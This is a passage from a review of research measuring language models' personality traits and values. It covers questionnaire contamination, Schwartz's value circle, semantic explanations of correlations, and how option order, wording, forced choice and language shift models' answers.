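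The distortion can also be specific to one trait. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) compared simulated respondents based on Qwen with 4,029 people on grit, the tendency to persevere towards long-term goals. Grit correlated with conscientiousness at 0.54 in the simulation and 0.56 in people. Checking only that correlation would have missed the distortion in openness, which correlated with grit at 0.37 in the simulation but only 0.08 in people.

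Familiarity with the questionnaires could also improve the results. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised questionnaire items, knew the scoring rules, and could produce a requested score. Most models showed signs of contamination on well-known questionnaires, including the 44-item one that Serapio-García and colleagues used. By contrast, the dark-trait scale that Peereboom and colleagues used appeared after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, and neither model's answers to it were suitable for factor analysis. This is weak evidence that familiarity made the difference, because models may reject nearly all statements about cruelty whether or not they have seen them before.

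### Whether a useful trait has to be a human one

Some critics object to the word "personality" itself. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* argues that models have no consciousness, autobiographical memory or internal states, and at most express a personality through regularities in their output.

Zierahn and colleagues make a more testable argument in *LLMs Aren't Human*. Personality traits in people are internal and stable over time and across situations. They also distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and describe it aptly. For models, the paper finds mixed or inconclusive evidence on internal traits, stability over time and influence on behaviour. It makes a stronger case that models fail the other three criteria. Many studies show that models' scores change with the prompt, most models share a similar desirable profile, and the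 test items describe human lives. The later comparison of 244 models strengthened the point about similar profiles but weakened the one about items, because adapted items can suit models.

In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues compare testing a language model's personality to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They accept that nobody can prove language models lack personality, and ask instead for evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that no item shows differential item functioning (DIF) between people and language models. The usual test begins by checking that the human factor model fits each group separately. It did not fit the language models' responses in the 2023 study or in the one by Peereboom and colleagues, so neither team could formally compare the groups.

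Sühr and colleagues also warn against reading much into human-like averages. In one reference sample, people's average Big Five scores were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced questionnaire scores 3, so its averages look human too.

One can reply that a behavioural dimension may be useful even if it is not a human trait. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality they measure "synthetic", and their statistics do not depend on whether a model has consciousness or memories. This addresses the objection to the word "personality", but it removes much of the reason for using human labels, which is that psychologists already know a good deal about how, for example, agreeable people behave. That knowledge comes from studying people. If a model's agreeableness is a different quantity, researchers have to establish each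 link with behaviour again, and models' descriptions of themselves often do not match what they do.

The critics want researchers to look for traits specific to models. Zierahn and colleagues suggest studying how strictly a model follows instructions, how it adapts to a conversation, and its style. The verbosity factor that Contreras found is one such trait, and it requires no assumption about a model's inner life. But a trait designed for models can also depend on which models a researcher includes. The verbosity factor changed when Contreras removed OpenAI's four models from the sample.

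## What value questionnaires show about structure

Schwartz's theory allows a stricter test than the Big Five does, because it also predicts how the values should correlate with one another. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 looked for structure in models' values and reached very different conclusions, largely because they used different respondents.

### A circle that depends on the prompt

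Rozen and colleagues gave six models the whole 57-item questionnaire in a single prompt, 300 times for each type of prompt. They calculated the correlations among the 19 values across the runs and mapped the values with multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together. The map for their comparison group of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups is roughly a circle, with the values in the order Schwartz predicted. The researchers rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and summed the squared distances that remained, so a perfect match scores 0. The table gives some of their results at a temperature of zero.

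| Model | Plain questionnaire | With a name | With a short persona | With an assigned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Answers to the plain questionnaire did not form anything like the circle of values found in humans. But at a temperature of zero, the runs differed only in whether the items described men or women, so the answers had little reason to vary. Gemma 2 27B showed no variation on some values, which made their correlations impossible to calculate. Failure to reproduce the circle from such data is therefore not evidence against a value dimension. Rozen and colleagues also found that in some plain runs, a model answered items on the same value inconsistently, which does count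 against such a dimension. They conclude that a model is not like an individual with a coherent set of priorities.

The circle appeared when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value. The prompt described that value with phrases from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, such as "obeying all rules and laws" and "being ambitious and successful". To find out why this worked, the researchers lined up the answers so that the assigned value was always at the same point on the circle, and averaged them. Scores were highest for the assigned value, lower for its neighbours, and lowest for values on the far side. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the averages followed a similar curve, close to a sine wave.

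A curve of this shape is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose the assigned value is at angle α and the model scores a value at angle β as

$$x_\beta = c + A\cos(\beta - \alpha)$$

where *c* is the average score and *A* the strength of the effect. If the assigned values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values across the runs is

$$r(\beta_1, \beta_2) = \cos(\beta_1 - \beta_2)$$

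With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart correlate at 0, and values directly opposite correlate at −1. Noise moves these correlations toward zero but keeps the pattern intact.

The models did generalise, since the prompt mentioned one value and they adjusted the others in roughly the right order. This suggests that a system prompt asking for obedience may also lower a model's stated support for independence, which could be useful for a developer to know. But the respondents here are in effect about 20 instructions to the same model, so the circle describes how that model's answers change with the instruction, not how GPT-4 differs from Gemini Pro.

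Some prompts worked about as well without mentioning a value. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 when the prompt gave only a title and surname, compared with 0.11 when it assigned a value. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with an age, gender, occupation and hobby (0.15) than with a value (0.17). Some models may infer from names and occupations what sort of person is answering, and the inferred people then differ along Schwartz's circle.

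### Five factors from models told what to desire

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, looked for dimensions specific to language models instead of adopting Schwartz's. They collected text that models had written, had a language model name the values in it, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 123 value words such as equity, boldness and punctuality. They sent the models being tested 123 requests for advice, each designed to bring out one of the values. Other language models extracted the opinions in the replies and scored how far these supported or opposed each value. The tested models never rated themselves, so any tendency of theirs to choose high numbers cannot explain the results.

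The study had 693 respondents, one for each combination of 33 models and 21 system prompts. One prompt was the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. The other 20 told the model that it desired something, using the value descriptions from Rozen and colleagues' study. A principal component analysis of the scores gave five factors.

| Factor | Words with the highest loadings | Cronbach's alpha | Strongest correlations with Schwartz's values |
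|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity 0.89, empathy 0.89, teamwork 0.87 | 0.96 | benevolence +0.65, universalism +0.41 |
| Risk-taking | challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, adventure 0.80 | 0.92 | security −0.78, conformity −0.72 |
| Rule-following | realism 0.71, order 0.69, responsibility 0.68 | 0.84 | security +0.62, conformity +0.42 |
| Self-competence | confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, proactivity 0.46 | 0.76 | achievement +0.66, stimulation +0.31 |
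| Rationality | objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 | universalism +0.47, hedonism −0.27 |

The alphas differ mainly because the factors contain different numbers of words. Social responsibility has 43 and rationality has four. By the formula for alpha given earlier, the mean correlation between words is about 0.34 for social responsibility and slightly higher, about 0.39, for rationality. Reliability is also a weak test here, because Ye and colleagues removed some words to raise it and chose to keep five factors partly because those factors were reliable.

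A high score on a factor can be a poor indicator of a particular value within it. Honesty loads on the social responsibility factor at only 0.50, far below equity or empathy. On the rule-following factor, the word "rule-following" has a loading of 0.45, and realism has the highest.

The risk-taking factor closely resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. It correlates negatively with security and conformity, and at about +0.6 with both self-direction and stimulation. This may not be independent support for Schwartz's theory, because the researchers had told some respondents to desire independence or excitement and others to desire safety or obedience. Those instructions may have produced this dimension in the answers, much as fine-tuning did in Wachter and colleagues' study of political views.

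Ye and colleagues do not report how much of the variation came from the 33 models and how much from the prompts. The prompts may well account for most of it, as personas did in the study of attention-deficit symptoms. To check, one could subtract each prompt's average score before running the analysis, so that only differences between models remain. One could also use only the 33 respondents with the ordinary assistant prompt, but 33 rows are too few for a reliable analysis of 123 words.

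The scoring could also have created some of the structure. Every reply counted towards all 123 values, so a reply in favour of fair treatment would raise the scores for equity, equality and justice together if the scoring model treated these words as similar. The correlations would then partly reflect the scoring model's word associations. Measuring equity from one set of replies and equality from another would reduce this problem.

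The five factors did not fit the answers well. Their comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.68 and RMSEA of 0.12 were both far from the usual cut-offs. Schwartz's four broad groups of values had a worse CFI (0.56) but a slightly better RMSEA (0.10). So even the researchers' own data give mixed evidence that the new system describes models better than Schwartz's.

### Models that share a position

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, conclude that models have an intrinsic value system. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, to 106 models. They asked each question in 625 versions, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The versions varied the economic pressure, social norms and community risks in the respondent's situation, as well as the respondent's position in a hierarchy. They compared the results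 with the answers of about 95,000 people who took the survey between 2017 and 2022.

The study scored every model and person on Schwartz's ten basic values. On a two-dimensional map of the scores, proprietary models formed tight clusters outside the human area, while open-weight models were more scattered and partly overlapped its edge. Such maps can distort distances, so distances in the original ten dimensions are more informative. Among the models listed individually, proprietary models were on average 0.98 from the human mean and open-weight models 0.75, while the average distance between people was 0.53. The open-weight Hunyuan 7B was only 0.41 from the mean, so not every model is outside the normal human range.

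Zhang and colleagues also compared whole distributions, treating a model's answers in different situations as one distribution and the answers of a group of people as another. The squared distance between them has two parts:

$$W^2 = \lVert \mu_m - \mu_h \rVert^2 + D$$

The first part is the squared distance between the model's average and the people's average, and *D* measures how much the two distributions differ in spread and shape. The difference in averages accounted for about 91.9% of the total. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

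This is good evidence of a shared profile, but it doesn't show that the ten values organise the models' answers. If every model's score on universalism rose by the same amount, the models' scores could differ more from people's without changing any correlation among the models' answers.

Five language models voted on which of the ten values each question measured, and the score for a value is the average over its questions, so the ten scores would exist whatever the respondents answered. The researchers did not look for dimensions in the answers. Some of the assignments are also strange. For example, all five language models assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, which conflict in Schwartz's theory. A respondent who calls friends "very important" therefore gets the highest possible score on that question for both values.

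Some scores may depend on very few questions. In a later part of the study, every reported change in two models' stimulation scores is a multiple of 0.125, as expected if each score averages one or two answers. If the main results used equally few questions for stimulation, a high score could reflect little more than the models' opinions about friends. This matters because stimulation is the highest-ranked value for many of the proprietary models and helps place most of them closest to the rarest of five human types, which includes 10.5% of people.

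The tightness of the clusters is also hard to interpret. About half of the listed models varied less than the people of any country did. But a country's spread comes from differences between people who answered for themselves, whereas a model's spread comes from one model answering the same questions in 625 imagined situations. A single person who did the same might also vary less than a whole country.

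The researchers also argue that models return to the same positions even though individual answers fluctuate. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji went with a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. This habit is stable, but it may be item-specific. The shared profile is still useful to someone deploying a model, because it describes the answers that models tend to give.

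### Ranking statements against each other

A model can endorse every good principle on a rating scale, but a ranking requires it to place some above others. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, a method in which respondents place statements into a fixed number of slots. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, with eight places in each of the end columns and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from first to last, and software divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts. A general tendency to agree doesn't affect the results, because the number of statements in each column is fixed.

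The researchers then ran a factor analysis across people instead of items. In this kind of analysis, a factor is a shared way of ranking the statements. They found three factors, which they named "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (eight) and "Liberty & Accountability" (five). Leaving out any one person hardly changed the factors.

The names are less convincing. Two of the eight lowest-ranked statements under Empathic Protection are that a society is failing morally if it tolerates widespread homelessness and hunger, and that unequal pay for the same work is unjust. Most of the highest-ranked statements under Civic Decency are about freedom of choice and equal rights, while those under Liberty & Accountability are mostly about helping others. The forced distribution probably explains some of the mismatch, because every respondent had to put eight of the 140 statements in the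 column labelled "extremely unacceptable", even though nearly all of them are principles that many people would accept.

The models' structures matched the human one poorly. The researchers used the three human factors as coordinates to give each statement a position in three-dimensional space. They made a similar arrangement from each model's answers and rotated it to match the human one. The highest correlation between the two sets of coordinates was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. Two unrelated arrangements of 140 points would have a correlation of about 0.1, because the rotation lines up chance similarities. Eight of the 19 correlations were below 0.15, so they are probably no better than chance. A second measure compared the distances between statements, and its highest value was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

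However, Zheng and colleagues built the two structures from different kinds of variation. The human factors come from disagreements between 35 people, while each model's arrangement comes from small differences among ten runs of the same model. A model that gave exactly the ranking of the largest human group in every run would have no variation, so its score would be undefined. This problem occurred in five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, for example, repeated their rankings perfectly. A fairer test would run one factor analysis on the 12 models' average rankings, as the researchers did with the 35 people, although 12 respondents are very few.

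A simpler comparison in the same study avoids the problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with each of the three human factors and kept the highest correlation. The median across models was 0.143 and the maximum was 0.332, so the models' priorities differed considerably from those of all three groups of people. It is less clear that the rankings reflect the models' own priorities. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the original one at only 0.10 at a temperature of zero and 0.30 at 0.7. Sorting 140 statements in one reply may be too difficult for a model to produce a meaningful ranking.

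The study also cannot confirm or refute Schwartz's circle, because 42 of its 140 statements are about concern for the welfare of all people and none are about stimulation, humility or control over resources.

### How much structure comes from the meaning of the words

A model that has only learned which value words go together, and holds none of the values, could also produce the circle that Rozen and colleagues found. Research on human questionnaires suggests that this is plausible. In *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues used text-processing algorithms to calculate how similar in meaning the items were in questionnaires about leadership, motivation and outcomes at work. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the patterns of people's answers.

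Even a system that cannot hold an opinion can reproduce some of these patterns. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) describes a test in which Lehtonen and colleagues generated answers to a questionnaire about automated vehicles using Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences by converting them into lists of numbers. They chose the response closest in meaning to an earlier one. The artificial answers accounted for 40% of the correlations between variables in people's answers.

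These results also raise doubts about human questionnaires. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) points out that similar items may draw similar answers even when they measure different things. But a correlation that follows from the items' meaning can still reflect a real value. People who care about honesty will usually agree with two differently worded statements in favour of it, which they can do consistently only because they understand both. The correlation alone does not show whether they care about honesty or merely understand the statements.

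Meaning includes more than shared vocabulary. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) measured how much more similar a questionnaire's items were within a psychological construct than across constructs. Comparing only vocabulary reproduced 82.9% of this difference, and 83.7% remained after the researchers paraphrased the items. Replacing a few words is therefore a weak check on whether meaning produces a factor. But similarity did not recover the whole structure. When a program grouped the paraphrased items without knowing the constructs, its groups agreed with the intended ones at only 0.089 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

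*semanticfa* (2026) introduces software for factor analysis based on wording alone. It reports that, for one clinical scale, the similarities in meaning between items had the same factor structure as people's answers. Researchers could run the same analysis on Schwartz's 57 items and compare the result with the circle Rozen and colleagues found in models' answers. A close match would mean that the circle shows little about the models beyond their understanding of the items.

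One result in Ye and colleagues' study counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that models produce the circle just by associating value words with one another. An earlier team had asked models to list the words that best represented their values, and had treated words that often appeared in the same list as related. Ye and colleagues analysed these lists and found that the relationships mostly contradicted Schwartz's theory. But the lists are a limited test of which value words models associate, because anyone writing a short list of values has a reason to leave out near-synonyms, which should be closest together on the circle.

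The semantic explanation accounts for the relationships between answers much better than for their average level. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* makes this distinction for human surveys. Similar wording can explain why people who agree with one item also agree with another, but not how strongly they agree with both. The same should hold for models. The conflict between independence and obedience does not determine which one a model will favour when the prompt assigns neither. A model's default profile therefore needs another explanation, which could be its training to give acceptable answers or its knowledge of which values people usually rank highly. Rozen and colleagues found that many combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, with correlations above 0.8.

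### Knowing a value and holding it

An experiment that assigns values to models cannot distinguish a model that always gives honest advice from one that follows whatever character the prompt describes. Both can predict that an honest person would refuse a bribe, return a lost wallet and admit a mistake. If a researcher tells them to answer as someone who values obedience, ambition or kindness, they could give identical answers, and both sets of answers would produce Schwartz's circular arrangement of values.

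The first requirement for separating them is that the researcher does not assign the values. Respondents could be whole models with their ordinary prompts, and the question would be whether their differences follow the pattern that the theory predicts. The analysis should also account for meaning. For each pair of items *j* and *k*, a researcher could fit

$$r_{jk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{jk} + \beta_2 v_{jk} + e_{jk}$$

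where *r* is the correlation between the two items across models, *s* is the similarity of their wording, and *v* is 1 if they concern the same value and 0 otherwise. If β₂ is clearly positive, models that favour a value in one item also tend to favour it in others whose wording is quite different. This would be better evidence of a dimension than any of the four studies provides. A β₂ near zero would be harder to interpret, because items about the same value are bound to have related meanings, and controlling for similarity may remove part of the real effect. Scoring would also have to allow for response bias, which could inflate β₂.

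Items would be more useful if the value at stake were not obvious. For example, a request to tidy up a company's accounts might include a payment that only makes sense as a bribe. A model that knows about honesty but isn't committed to it has less reason to answer such an item in line with its questionnaire answers. A very capable model might still recognise the item's purpose, so the test would work better if researchers also checked whether the model mentions the value or can identify it.

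Resistance to instructions is another possible sign of commitment. If a model has only learned what the values mean, its answers should follow whichever value the prompt describes, but if it is committed to one of them, it should be harder to move away from that value than from others. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the situations in their prompts shifted the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most and those for universalism and benevolence least. Some of this difference may come from the number of questions used for each score, because an average of many answers usually moves less than an average of two. A fair comparison would use the same number of questions for each value.

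Rozen and colleagues suggest comparing models at different stages of training to separate what they learn from text in pretraining from what they learn later. This could show where the circle comes from. If a base model produces the circle as well as its instruction-trained version does, knowledge from text is probably enough to produce it. A further test would train a model to behave dishonestly and then repeat the questionnaire with assigned values. If the circle stayed the same while the model's conduct became much worse, its knowledge of values would clearly be separate from any commitment to them.

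## How far answers change with wording, option order and language

Researchers can usually write the prompt for a values test in more than one way. A prompt perturbation is a change in wording, option order, format or language that is meant to preserve the question's meaning. If a model rejects bribes when "disagree" is the first option and accepts them when it is the last, its answer reflects the order of the options more than any view on bribery. Studies of prompt perturbations have found answers ranging from nearly random to about as consistent as people's, partly because the studies measured different things.

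### Answers, averages and rankings

A change in wording, option order or language can alter a model's answer to one item, its average over many items, or its rank among other models. Suppose model A averages 4.2 on an honesty scale and model B averages 4.0. If a new prompt raises one of A's answers by a point and lowers another by a point, A's average is still 4.2. If the prompt raises both models' averages by 0.5, their scores change relative to people's, but A still ranks above B. If it raises A's average by 0.1 and B's by 0.5, B overtakes A.

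A study of one of these changes therefore doesn't show how much the others matter. Rankings are especially fragile when models have similar scores, and this is also true of benchmarks that don't measure values. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 25 benchmark tasks. In 15 of them, some pairs of paraphrased prompts produced negatively correlated rankings, so models that ranked high with one wording tended to rank low with the other.

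### Option order and labels

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested how seven kinds of change to the prompt affect models' answers to exam questions and to questions about values and opinions, which have no correct answers. They used instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero and required them to choose one labelled option. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer, so a model that gives the same answer to eight of ten versions scores 0.8.

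| Change | Exam questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Changing the words that carry a question's meaning had little effect on answers, but changing its presentation had more, especially for value questions. The researchers suggest that answers to exam questions are more stable because there is a correct answer, whereas on a value question the model may use the wording or the options as cues for how to respond. The changes with the largest effect also differed between models, so a model that answers consistently when questions are paraphrased may still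 change its answers when the options are reordered.

The figures for option order are so low that they need checking. A model's consistency on an exam question cannot be lower than the share of versions it answers correctly. If 0.485 measures consistency in the content of the answers, the models got fewer than half of the reordered exam questions right, although the exams include school science questions that even small models usually answer well. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to their original meaning, but they do not mention doing the same for reordered value questions. If they compared letters instead of content, a model that chose the same answer wherever it appeared would count as inconsistent, and one that always chose the first option would count as perfectly consistent.

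Other studies leave little doubt that option order matters, whatever the exact size of the effect. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, summarises earlier tests by the same team. All nine models in those tests chose an option more often when it was listed last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one option more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, were less affected by order.

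Reordering the options can also shift the average answer in one direction. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of different social groups and reversed the options for half of the samples. With the answers converted back to the original scale, the averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The original order gave the higher average in every group. Reverse-keyed items reveal a similar preference for one end of the scale, but the preference here is for a position in the list, so reversing the list tests it more directly.

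In the first large study of the problem, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to choose "A". When the researchers randomised the order, the answers were spread almost evenly across the options. As a result, the models seemed to resemble whichever social groups had the most evenly spread answers.

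Those results may not describe newer or larger models. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that most of the tested models with fewer than 34 billion parameters preferred answer options in certain positions, but the larger ones did not. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that nine models generally failed to reproduce the known effects of survey presentation on people's answers, and reacted to changes that make no significant difference to people.

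Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with the four options in ascending or descending order, and replied either with a number alone or with the text of the option. Changing the order or the reply format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who used only one format could therefore mistake its effect for a cultural difference.

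The comparison with countries makes the models look somewhat less stable than they are. Individual differences largely cancel out in a national average, so countries vary much less than individuals do. Asking the same people the same questions in both formats would give a fairer baseline.

### Forced and open answers

A multiple-choice question can also lead a model to express an opinion it otherwise would not. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. It has 62 statements and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that used it on language models told the models to choose an answer.

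Without that instruction, three of the four GPT versions tested never chose a permitted option, and the most compliant of the ten models failed to choose one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of these invalid responses. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice discards these ambivalent responses, which may be what real users would usually see.

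Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in the multiple-choice format but usually disagreed in its own writing, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so the reversals may come more from a general tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other than from different views on each issue. In a sample of 200 written responses, 79% disagreed with the statement.

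Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Röttger and colleagues the same year, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The models they tested were usually only somewhat less consistent in open answers than in multiple-choice ones. The difference was larger for some models, and Llama 2 was more consistent in open answers. Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from their questions, since Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as national parks, on which models were more consistent.

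Later work has shown that giving a model a neutral option can matter as much as letting it answer in its own words. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of saving lives in 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. The ranking could reflect a slight but real tendency that the neutral option conceals, or it could be a by-product of forcing the model to choose between things it treats as equal. Either way, reporting the ranking would be misleading without mentioning that the model always chose "no preference" when that option was available.

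Refusals remain a problem in studies from 2026. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, but excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the voting analysis because it refused 98% of the time in the main condition. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five question formats to ask eight models about outcomes such as their own shutdown. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions. Across all models, the share of usable answers ranged from 71.9% when models had to give an exchange rate between two outcomes to 92.3% when the question described costs of increasing intensity in words. Refusal rates therefore depend partly on the question format, and a study that drops refusals can describe only the models and items that suit its format.

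### Wording, reasoning and conversation history

Small changes in an instruction can alter a model's answers without changing its broad political classification. Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the same 62 statements with ten slightly different instructions, for example asking how the model "perceives" a statement instead of asking for its opinion. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 statements and Mistral 7B to 14. GPT-3.5's economic score, on a scale from −10 to +10, was −1.5 with one wording and −3.2 with another. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten wordings. The researchers recommended making claims about a model's values in particular settings instead of general claims.

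Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent as people across paraphrases and across related questions on a topic, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers used the probabilities that a model assigned to each question's options, while a person's chosen option counted as a probability of 1 and the rest as 0. If a paraphrase lowers a model's support for euthanasia from 55% to 45%, its preferred answer flips, but its inconsistency score is close to zero. A person whose view shifts just as slightly, and who gives the opposite answer as a result, receives the highest possible inconsistency score for two versions of a question. The same measure may explain why base models appeared more consistent than their instruction-trained versions, because a model that gives the options similar probabilities on every question will show little change.

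Consistency also varied by topic. On Moore and colleagues' measure, which runs from 0 (perfectly consistent) to about 0.46 (maximally inconsistent), the instruction-trained Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. An overall figure would hide this difference. Inconsistent answers about euthanasia aren't always a fault, because someone may reasonably consider it moral in some cases and still oppose legalising it.

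*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) used more than two million responses to examine how the order of questionnaire items affects models' answers. The main questionnaires were a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item scale of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits. The models answered the items one at a time, in 250 random orders, with their earlier answers in view. In another condition, the researchers used 100 paraphrases of each item.

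Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had an average standard deviation above 0.3 per item on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, an item that receives a 4 in 90% of the orders and a 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. If a trait score averages nine such items, its standard deviation is 0.1 when the items vary independently, but stays at 0.3 when they all rise and fall together. Earlier answers in the conversation could well push later ones in the same direction, so 0.1 may be too low.

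Conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. Reasoning before answering usually increased variability, apparently because the justifications differed between runs. Rewriting the items to suit language models did not reduce variability, which weakens the explanation that models answer erratically only because human questionnaires include items about bodies and feelings.

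Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Their results don't establish this, because the researchers varied prompts and compared existing models without testing other architectures. They also found that larger models were more consistent, but some of the difference may come from those models' more extreme scores, since an answer of 5, the top of the scale, can only move down.

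Khan and colleagues found that the effect of an instruction can depend on the value being tested. They had models judge pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six values, as did asking the model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers treat these roles as trivial variations, but a career coach and a hiring manager could have good reasons to prefer different letters, so a change in ratings between roles doesn't necessarily show that a model's values are unstable.

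### Language

Translation changes every word of a question, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Moore and colleagues found that large models gave fairly consistent answers in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested models on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian and found few significant differences between languages. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. The researchers also trained two models towards left-wing or right-wing views using only English text. The answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, which suggests that much of whatever produces these answers is shared across the languages.

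Weeber and colleagues first tested 15 models for sensitivity to wording and kept only the six that passed at least half of the tests on average. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking noise for a difference between languages, but it means their conclusion applies to models already known to be fairly stable.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much larger differences with the Political Compass. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions, with each statement in a separate conversation, and averaged the results of four runs. The table shows the economic scores, where lower numbers are further left.

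| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model was left of centre in every language, and 14 of the 15 model-language combinations were on the libertarian side of the social axis. But four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. Some of these reversals mean little, because the three OpenAI models were almost tied in English. Others are substantial. For example, Mistral Large was 0.8 points to the right of GPT-3.5 in English but 5.3 points to its left in French.

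Language itself may be only part of the cause. The researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with machine translations and found much the same shifts. They then reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. After this rewording, GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right in Spanish, and four of the five models shifted clearly to the left. In English alone, the rewording moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as many of the differences between languages. On a different political questionnaire, scores still varied with language, but often in a different direction.

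Answers to two versions can correlate highly despite such shifts, because shifting every answer by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Across all models, answers to the original and reworded English statements still correlated at 0.92.

Newer models also differ in how stable their answers are across languages, so a finding about one model may not hold for another. In Barmettler's study, which used official voting information in German, French, Italian and Romansh, consistency ranged from 50% for Mistral Large to 98% for GPT-5.4.

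### Dependable averages from unstable answers

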